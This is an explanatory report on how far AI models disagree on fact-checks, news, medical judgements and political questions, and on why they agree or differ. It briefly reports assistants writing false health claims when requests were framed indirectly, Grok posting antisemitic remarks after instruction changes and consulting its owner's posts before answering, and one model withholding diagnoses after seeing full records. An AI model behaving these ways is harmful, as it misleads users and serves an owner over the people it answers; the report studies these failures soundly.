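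The labels also exaggerate the disagreement. On 329 of the 672 disputed claims, the systems' answers were only one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. In the Hacker News discussion *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to the claim that all almonds are grown in California. Four systems labelled it False and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled it Misleading. Either label would lead a reader to reject the claim. The prompt did not allow explanations, so the systems could not show that they agreed on the facts.

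The models also use the scale differently. Claude Opus 4.7 gave one of the two middle labels to 45 percent of claims, while Gemini 3 Pro without search did so for 6 percent. These differences cannot easily explain the 211 claims that at least one system labelled True and another labelled False. But three of the five systems had no web search, and because the claims were recent, some may have concerned events after the models' training.

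Lenz repeated the exercise in the summer with new claims and newer models (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). This time the researchers gave all five models web search, defined each label and asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict. They also replaced Misleading with two labels, Mixed and Mostly False. The models still disagreed on 63 percent of the 997 claims that could be scored, but alpha rose to 0.77 and only 3 percent of claims received both a True and a False.

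Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two rounds because the scale changed. Some verdicts that would otherwise have been False probably became Mostly False, a new label. But even if pairs such as True and Mostly False count as contradictions, the share of contradictions is 11 percent, about half of the 21 percent in May. Flat contradictions became much rarer while the rate of any dissent barely changed, so that rate is a poor guide to how seriously models disagree.

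Neither round shows which verdicts were right. Humans find this task hard too. Jordanov cites an earlier collection of 4,568 claims on which human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.619.

### Questions about the day's news

Models agree far more when a question has one short, checkable answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took new articles from six regional BBC News services and had a model turn them into multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as which city would host a round of peace talks. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions within about a day of the articles' publication.

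The team also wrote English questions with a small false premise for four of the chatbots. One asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the figure in the article came from a different organisation. A chatbot could answer correctly by choosing "insufficient information".

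| Chatbot | All news questions | Hindi questions | False-premise questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

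The first three columns of figures show the share of correct answers, which also limits how much the chatbots can disagree. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 4.4 percent of the news questions and Grok on 5.0 percent, so the two must have given the same correct answer to at least 90.6 percent. On the false-premise questions, Grok was right 51 points more often than GPT-5, so those two must have given different answers to at least 51 percent. A small mistake in the question turned fairly close agreement into disagreement on most questions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score of 19 percent may not describe ChatGPT today. The false-premise test also covered only 100 questions per chatbot.

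Detecting a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro detected the most false premises but often failed to find the right answer afterwards. Grok detected fewer but often found the correct facts anyway. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time, so it would often have confirmed the mistake of someone who misremembered a news story.

Most errors on the ordinary questions began with the web search. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7 percent it found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives an example from the Hindi questions. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but one chatbot found an English-language site that said 10 to 12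 percent and answered 10. Chatbots that find different sources could therefore give people different numbers even if each reports its source accurately.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where their average accuracy was 79.3 percent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 percent in the other five services. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely, and BBC Hindi carried more of the local stories that chatbots handle badly in every language. Chatbots from all four companies also gave similar wrong answers, so a person who checked one against another might have found that they agreed and still been misled.

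The chatbots also relied on different sources when they answered correctly. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude in none. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and chatbots from companies that respect those restrictions will cite it less, so the difference probably reflects legal choices as well as search quality.

The accuracy figures are close to a best case, because BBC articles are easy to find online and the answer options helped the chatbots. On one later day, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without options, and accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with them to about 71 percent without. The chatbots' accuracy ranking stayed the same.

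### Long answers about elections

The company Forum AI gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts about news and current events and reported that answers about the US midterm elections had a 90 percent chance of being flawed. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* defines a flaw as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Factual errors appeared in nearly 36 percent of the election answers, according to a Bloomberg report on the study that The Star published as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. At least half of the election answers must therefore have been flawed only because of their lean or their sources.

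The chatbots differed widely in accuracy. Across all topics, Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives scores of 91.1 percent for ChatGPT, 75.4 for Gemini, 58.9 for Claude and 57.1 for Grok. That nearly reverses the ranking in the Stanford audit, where Grok came second and GPT-5 fifth. In that audit, Suzgun and colleagues checked one detail per question, while Forum AI looked for any error in a whole answer. If an answer contained ten factual statements and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, only about 60 percent of such answers would be free of errors. A chatbot that writes longer or more detailed answers could therefore score badly even if its statements were as reliable as another chatbot's.

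Forum AI's results also depend heavily on its grader. The company describes the responses as "expert-judged", but the judge was its own AI model, built with advice from experts. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Separately, *AI and Elections*, by the US group States United, found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, although AI platforms were becoming more accurate.

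### The same question on different days

A single chatbot can also give different facts to people who ask on different days. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers repeated answers to 22 of those questions, which range from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff checked the answers by hand.

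Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. But it also found a few clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. Models also presented outdated information as current and described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Such variation may also account for some of the disagreement in Lenz's summer data, because Jordanov and colleagues asked each model about each claim only once.

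### Which facts divide models

Models seldom split widely over claims that are plainly true or plainly false. In Lenz's summer data, when at least three of the five models labelled a claim True, all five did so 54 percent of the time. The figure was 51 percent for False and 5 to 11 percent for the three labels in between. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a rater unsure about Mixed can move in either direction, while one unsure about True can move in only one. Disagreement also varied by subject, with verdicts two or more steps apart on 13 percent of history claims and 30 percent of health claims.

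Chatbots have more trouble with recent events than with older ones. Forum AI found factual errors in 44 percent of answers about breaking news and in 26 percent of answers to questions that stay relevant over time. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents Grok's conflicting verdicts as false war footage spread on X. Full Fact has also recorded chatbot mistakes on claims it had not yet covered, and Grok once said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. In the first hours of a story, a search may turn up false posts before anyone has published a reliable correction.

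The wording of a question can lead models to disagree even when the facts are settled, as the false-premise test showed. Answers to a question such as "Do I need ID to vote?" can also differ if the rules depend on where in the UK the person lives and only one assistant mentions this.

Someone who uses only one assistant gets little warning when models disagree about a claim. Jordanov and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. When all five gave a 9 or 10, their verdicts differed by two or more steps on only 3 percent of claims. When at least one gave a 6 or lower, the figure was 54 percent. But 76 percent of all ratings were 9 or 10, and the models used the scale differently, so the useful signal was the lowest of the five ratings, which someone using one assistant would usually not see.

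## How far do models disagree on medical questions?

Models agree almost completely about medical statements that experts have endorsed. They disagree much more often when the choice depends on a patient's values or when information is missing. In one comparison, 11 models gave the same verdict on 29 of 31 statements about obesity treatment. In another, three models read the same patient records, and about two-thirds of the time they disagreed on whether to name a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. Doctors disagree about hard cases too, so two models can differ without either having made a mistake.

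### How often physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer medical questions. In each case, at least two physicians had judged whether a model's answer met a particular standard. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

Those physicians were grading text, but direct clinical judgements also vary. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75 percent concordance, and only 48 percent on borderline samples. In trials of the standard criteria for major depression, kappa was just 0.28.

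Physicians seem to disagree more when a question is missing information than when medical knowledge is uncertain. When a HealthBench question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for questions with no such uncertainty. When the medicine was uncertain, the odds were no higher. But even missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest differed from case to case in ways the analysis could not predict.

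### Fifty dilemmas without a right answer

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 US physicians on VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 cases, each with a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations.

One case concerns a baby born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, but may have a lasting disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the benefits of the procedures don't justify the harm. The law and the hospital's policy allow either course, and the decision can't wait. The physician or model must recommend either continued intensive care or comfort care.

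VALUEPRISM describes each choice in terms of four values that medical ethicists commonly use:

- **Autonomy:** letting patients decide about their own care.
- **Beneficence:** doing what is best for the patient's health and well-being.
- **Nonmaleficence:** not exposing the patient to harm that a doctor could have predicted.
- **Justice:** distributing benefits, risks and resources fairly.

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each value. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Every case had to involve a trade-off, with no option better in every respect.

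In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave each model every case ten times through a developer interface. They told the models to answer as an experienced physician and to pick one option. The 25 physicians answered each case once. Neither group saw the value labels.

Individual models were far more consistent with themselves than the physicians were with one another. Chandak and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers to a case match and 1 when they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models the median entropy was zero, so all ten of the model's answers matched on at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, which is equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.244.

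A model was also no more likely to vary its answer when asked again about the cases that divided physicians most. Someone who repeated a question to the same model to check whether a decision was closely balanced would usually get the same recommendation and learn nothing about how doctors would split.

The models stayed consistent without the instruction to choose. When Chandak and colleagues removed it and retested ten of the models, about 99 percent of answers still recommended one option. Rewording also had little effect. In a test of three models, paraphrases changed fewer than 9 percent of recommendations on average, compared with 3 percent when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of a value-laden sentence, such as by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23 percent.

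The written explanations were more balanced than the verdicts. On average, they mentioned 86 percent of the values at stake, counting the two sides equally. A patient would therefore usually read something about the case for the other option, but would not learn how many doctors would have chosen it.

### Working out values from choices

A single choice reveals little about a model's priorities because it involves several values at once. Across 50 cases, however, a model that puts autonomy first will tend to pick the option that favours autonomy, even when the other values favour a different option. VALUEPRISM uses this pattern to estimate how much weight a model gives each value.

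The first step is to turn the labels into numbers: +1 if an option promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's number from the first option's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. Chandak and colleagues then look for the four weights, w, that best fit all of a model's choices in the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

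Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. If a model often chooses options with a positive Δ for autonomy, the fit gives autonomy a larger weight. A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent:

share of a value = exp(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression for all four values)

The constant 0.262 is the setting that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

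One of the cases is a psychiatric emergency in which the choice is whether to hold a patient involuntarily. According to the labels, a hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that letting the patient go has exactly the opposite labels. Then Δ is +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice, and the two equations combine into

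ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × 0.262 × ln[(share_B × share_N) / (share_A × share_J)]

For GPT-5.2, the fraction in square brackets is (0.676 × 0.121) / (0.061 × 0.142), or about 9.4. The right-hand side is then about 1.18, which corresponds to a 76 percent chance of recommending the hold. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the other published profiles:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Implied chance of a hold |
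|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% | 52% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 26% |
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | 46% |

Claude leans towards the hold because it gives most weight to avoiding harm, while GPT-5.2 does so because it gives most weight to the patient's benefit. DeepSeek leans the other way, mainly because of how it weighs justice. These percentages describe a tendency across cases with the same labels and don't predict the answer for one patient. On the actual case, both the models and the physicians were sharply divided. Most models give nearly the same answer each time they are given the same case.

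The shares also make the differences look larger than they are. GPT-5.2's shares for beneficence and autonomy differ by a factor of 11, but in a case with one point of beneficence against one point of autonomy, the equation predicts that GPT-5.2 would choose beneficence only about 65 percent of the time.

### Where the models differ from the physicians

Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range of the physician panel. The other four were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the weight, compared with 44 percent for the pooled physicians. GPT-5.2 was furthest from the panel. Its maker, OpenAI, helped fund the study.

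Every model gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any individual physician did. A patient who consulted several models would therefore find that their priorities differed, but that no model gave the patient's own wishes as much weight as the pooled physicians did.

However, the panel is not a neutral standard. Chandak and colleagues recruited its physicians mainly through US academic medical centres, and doctors elsewhere may weigh autonomy differently.

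The labels are also open to dispute. Eight physicians who relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels agreed with one another only 59 percent of the time. Refitting the profiles with their labels changed the top value for six of the 12 models, but Gemini and Mistral remained closest to the panel, and GPT-5.2, Grok and Sonar Pro remained furthest from it. Findings about how far a model is from the panel are therefore more reliable than findings about which value it puts first, such as avoiding harm for Claude.

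A model's profile can also change between versions. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave autonomy 12 percent of the weight, about twice as much as GPT-5.2. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six of the 50 cases, and its overall profile was just inside the physicians' range.

### A varied set of models, but one for each patient

The models differed in their priorities about as much as the physicians did. Chandak and colleagues measured the gap between two priority profiles with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.0998 between models and 0.1135 between physicians. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few models and physicians, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

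The recommendations themselves were more alike. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60 to 92 percent of cases, and pairs of physicians in 38 to 82 percent. Models with different priorities can still choose the same option when it satisfies both sets of priorities. Some of the physicians' disagreement may reflect inconsistency, since each physician answered every case only once and might have answered differently on another day.

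Variety among models matters to patients only if patients consult more than one model. Suppose a panel of 25 physicians splits 18 to 7 on a case. If many patients in that situation each saw a randomly chosen panel member, about 28 percent would get the minority recommendation. If they all used the same model, nearly all would probably get the same recommendation, which could be the one most of the physicians rejected.

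Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture", in which a single system's priorities reach everyone who relies on it. Patients of human doctors have some protection because they can change doctors or seek a second opinion, and care teams discuss difficult cases. Consulting several models might offer similar protection, but VALUEPRISM did not test whether that leads to better recommendations.

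### Endorsed statements and judgement calls

Models can look nearly unanimous when they are asked about statements that experts have approved. Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, asked 11 models whether they agreed with 31 statements from an international federation of obesity surgeons. All the models agreed with 29 of the statements.

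That test is easy to pass because experts had endorsed every statement, so a program that always replied "agree" would have got a perfect score. Several statements are also hard to reject, such as one calling for more research. The paper reports a kappa of 0.81, but this doesn't match its table. Only three of the 341 answers were dissents, which would give a kappa of about 0.06, because chance agreement is very high when nearly every answer is the same.

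The few splits were mild. One statement was that there is too little strong evidence to recommend routine use of weight-loss drugs before surgery. Qwen2.5-Max and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. But Qwen acknowledged in its explanation that strong evidence "may be limited" and recommended deciding case by case, so its reasoning was much closer to the experts' view than its label was.

The models' unanimity was more misleading on another statement, that weight-loss drugs can enhance the benefit of endoscopic treatments. All 11 models agreed with it, but only 74 percent of the experts did. Most of the models cited small pilot studies, case series and reviews, and large randomised trials do not yet exist. Someone who checked several assistants would have found complete agreement on a point that about a quarter of the specialists did not accept.

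Models agree less when they have to choose among several plausible treatments. In *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning*, Agharia, Soroush and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97 multiple-choice questions about bone and joint cases. Clinicians had already voted on the answers on the website OrthoBullets. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. These figures seem to be based on whether each model matched the clinicians' most popular answer, so two models that both missed it may count as agreeing even if they chose different options.

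Agharia and colleagues classed 46 of the questions as controversial because the clinicians' top two answers were less than 25 percentage points apart. Adding up the results for each specialty shows that the models chose the most popular answer on 41 to 57 percent of the controversial questions, compared with 75 to 80 percent of the others. When a model chose a different answer on a controversial question, it was often one that a large minority of clinicians had also chosen, so the model was not necessarily wrong. The most popular answer can also be a poor one, because the votes record clinicians' preferences, not patients' outcomes.

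In a 2023 test with the same questions, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard agreed with a kappa of 0.40. Newer models may therefore agree more, although the highest recent figure comes from a different pair, Grok and Gemini.

### When to diagnose and when to ask

Models can disagree about whether there is enough evidence to give a diagnosis, as well as about which diagnosis is right. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, created 200 situations by revealing 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient records. In each situation, Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra had to name a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician, without being told how much evidence was hidden.

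At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini and GPT differed in 34 percent, Qwen and Gemini in 51 percent, and Qwen and GPT in 62 percent. Those figures imply that all three chose different actions in 17 situations. In the most common disagreement, Qwen asked for more information while the other two gave a diagnosis.

Even after the models had seen the full record, at least two of them disagreed in 37 of 50 cases. At that stage, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92 percent of the time, while Qwen still asked for more information half the time, although none was left. The models therefore differ in how much evidence they require before giving a diagnosis.

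Neither giving a diagnosis readily nor withholding one is clearly better in general, because withholding prevents some errors but also some correct answers. When Qwen chose an extra fact to see, that fact made it more likely to give a diagnosis but did not reliably make its diagnoses more accurate. The difference between models could still be large for a patient, because one assistant might offer an explanation for a symptom while another asks a question or recommends seeing a doctor.

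### Questions with established answers

When research has settled a question, a model that contradicts the evidence is wrong, however many people share its view. An audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026 checked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) for such errors on topics that attract misinformation. The researchers put 50 questions to each chatbot in February 2025, so the results describe models that are now nearly two years old. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

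Experts rated 49.6 percent of chatbots' answers to medical questions as problematic, including 19.6 percent as highly problematic, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP. Overall quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict and Gemini gave the fewest.

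The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, so public controversy does not explain where they failed. Question format mattered more, since 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions. A chatbot may therefore give a sound answer to a closed question about whether a treatment works, but poor advice when asked to list treatments.

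Chatbots with similar error rates can still make different errors. The choice of chatbot can also affect how often patients get problematic answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) typed 222 ordinary patient questions into four chatbots in late 2024 and had physicians grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The share of problematic answers ranged from 22 percent for Claude to 43 percent for Llama.

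All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions, and all four failed on nine. On the other 133 questions, or 60 percent, whether a patient got an acceptable answer depended on which chatbot they used. The chatbots failed on the same questions more often than chance would predict. If each had failed independently at its own rate, all four would have failed together on only about two questions.

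The most common fault was not asking for information the answer depended on. One of the nine questions was what to do about bleeding during pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is. If four chatbots all fail to ask how far along it is, they can give matching advice that is unsafe.

Assistants differ most sharply when someone asks for falsehoods. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues tested six assistants in November 2025 with 90 requests, some direct and some indirectly framed, for false health content such as claims that vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT and Claude never produced the content. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with nearly all the indirect ones, while Copilot, Grok and Meta AI often complied with both.

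These results show which assistants could help a person produce false material for others to read, not what the assistants would tell someone who sincerely asked whether vaccines cause autism. The results depended on more than the underlying model, since Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Safeguards also don't always improve with time. Copilot refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023 but complied with 14 of 30 in 2025.

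## Why do models agree so often, and what makes them differ?

Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT ran on the same family of models, yet only Copilot wrote false health claims on request. Training is therefore only part of what determines an assistant's answer. A company first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts it using human ratings and written rules. It then adds standing instructions and usually connects the model to a search engine. Models learn from much of the same text, which mostly makes them alike. The later steps can make them more alike or more different, and owners and governments can change some of those steps within hours.

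### Shared training text

A model first learns to predict the next word in its training text, so two models that learn from much the same text pick up the same facts, phrases and arguments. Developers now rarely publish what text they train on, but the sources for older models overlapped heavily. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that 60 percent of GPT-3's training sample came from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, 22 percent from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 3 percent from Wikipedia. Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, took 82 percent of its sample from Common Crawl and 4.5 percent from Wikipedia.

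Reddit mattered to GPT-3 mainly because OpenAI used links posted by Reddit users to choose other web pages for the training data. Brookings attributes chatbots' leftward lean partly to Reddit, which it describes as the source of a plurality of training text, but published breakdowns of training data don't support that description.

Models from different companies can produce very similar text. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one built on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver". All of the models had received further training after their initial training on text, so the result can't show how much of the similarity comes from that text.

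A more direct test is to change only the training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two small models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models generally moved in the expected direction, but not far. Training text shapes a model's politics, but a modest amount of new text doesn't easily undo the effect of earlier text.

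### Human ratings and written rules

In the next stage, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to write replies that the second model scores highly.

This stage can greatly change the opinions a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with US opinion polls. Models without this training came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI models that had received it came closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of these models expressed more than 99 percent approval of President Biden, so its answers also showed almost none of the public's disagreement. Companies that hire similar raters would shift their models' opinions in the same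 direction.

Some agreement between models may be unintended. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained scoring models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The models still scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, especially on climate, energy and labour unions.

Developers also write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its "constitution" and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Both documents ask for balance on contested political questions, which makes the two companies' models more alike. But a change of policy can make even two versions of one model differ. When Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer and added context. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused despite repeated requests, or said it was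 choosing arbitrarily.

### How developers test for balance

Both companies have published tests of political balance. Anthropic's, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a request for an essay defending a Democratic policy and a request for one defending a Republican policy. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

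OpenAI's test, from October 2025, covers 100 topics with about 500 prompts, whose wording runs from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than its earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

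Brookings objects that outsiders can't tell how the companies built these tests or whether a developer could game them. Anthropic has since answered part of that objection by releasing its prompts and grading instructions. A larger limitation is that Anthropic's test lets the user choose the side, so a model could help both sides equally well and still favour one when nobody specifies a side. Grok 4's score of 96 percent is therefore compatible with a strong Republican preference in Convovo's forced votes, and Convovo also tested a later version. Both sets of scores are for models from 2025, so they can't settle the dispute between OpenAI and the Washington Post over GPT-5.5.

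### Instructions and search results

Users usually can't see the standing instructions a company gives its model, which take effect at once and need no retraining. In the LessWrong replication of the Post's test, removing all of these instructions cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers by more than half.

The effect of search results depends on the question. Truth Search, the assistant on President Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity. Brookings found that it cited only a few outlets, all conservative-leaning. It still scored left of centre on both axes of the Political Compass Test and fell into the "outsider left" group on a Pew Research Center quiz. But Grok's Republican preference in Convovo's test disappeared when Parikh switched web search off.

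A likely reason for the contrast is that a model can answer a general question about values from its training, but that training includes little about most candidates for Congress, so the model must rely on what it finds by searching. Many of the articles that Truth Search cited also had little to do with the question. One answer about public broadcasting cited a single article on that subject, alongside others on education, Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

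### How Elon Musk has changed Grok

Grok is the clearest case of an owner openly trying to change a model's politics. In 2023 Musk promised an AI that would seek "maximum truth". When an early version scored left of centre that December, he blamed "woke" material online and said xAI would move Grok closer to neutral. In June 2025 he proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining it on the result.

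Most of the documented changes were to Grok's instructions:

- **February 2025.** Users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said that an employee had added it without approval, and removed it.
- **May 2025.** Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit and began publishing Grok's instructions.
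- **July 2025.** xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised, blamed newly added instructions and took them out.

Later that July, Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. xAI then changed Grok's instructions to discourage this.

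One edit to Grok seems to have followed directly from a complaint by Musk. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and wrote, "Will fix in the morning." According to Brookings, the version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings thinks retraining explains most of the shifts in Grok's answers, but one night is very little time to retrain and test a large model, so new instructions more likely caused this one.

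Grok did move right more broadly, but unevenly. The New York Times asked the May and July 2025 versions the same political questions. More than half of the answers moved right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third moved left, mostly on social issues. In Brookings' test, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier study, but on Pew's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal".

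### Rules in China and the United States

China regulates what models may write. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. A technical document of February 2024 set numerical thresholds. Developers had to prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. They also had to prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The model could refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so one that avoided politics altogether would fail.

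In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused under 3 percent.

Censorship of the Chinese internet also removes material from the training text, which could by itself explain some of the gap. If it were the main cause, the language of the prompt should matter a lot, because English text about China is far less censored. But Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin mattered more than the prompt's language. That points to deliberate choices by developers, although Pan and Xu couldn't observe those choices directly. Models subject to the rules also differ from one another. For example, MiniMax's model lacked the slant on disputes involving China that both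 Qwen models showed.

The United States has used its purchasing power instead. President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how they trained and tested the model. The order doesn't govern what companies sell to the public, but a company that wants federal customers may prefer to maintain one model for everybody.

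People disagree about what counts as neutral. Brookings points out that the order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", so a model might have to drop one side's vocabulary to count as neutral. Brookings tested the chatbots within months of the order and before the guidance existed, so its finding that only Grok had shifted is weak evidence about the effect of either.

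### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the US government began operating its own chatbot, America.gov, which answers questions in plain language from about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages it used. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built the chatbot and the General Services Administration runs it. It uses Grok and Google's Gemini. From 2027 people should also be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare and passports.

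The America.gov chatbot's first answers contradicted President Trump, who was launching it. According to an Associated Press report by Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, the chatbot said that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. It attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. It also said the Pentagon houses the Department of Defense, which Trump has rebranded the Department of War.

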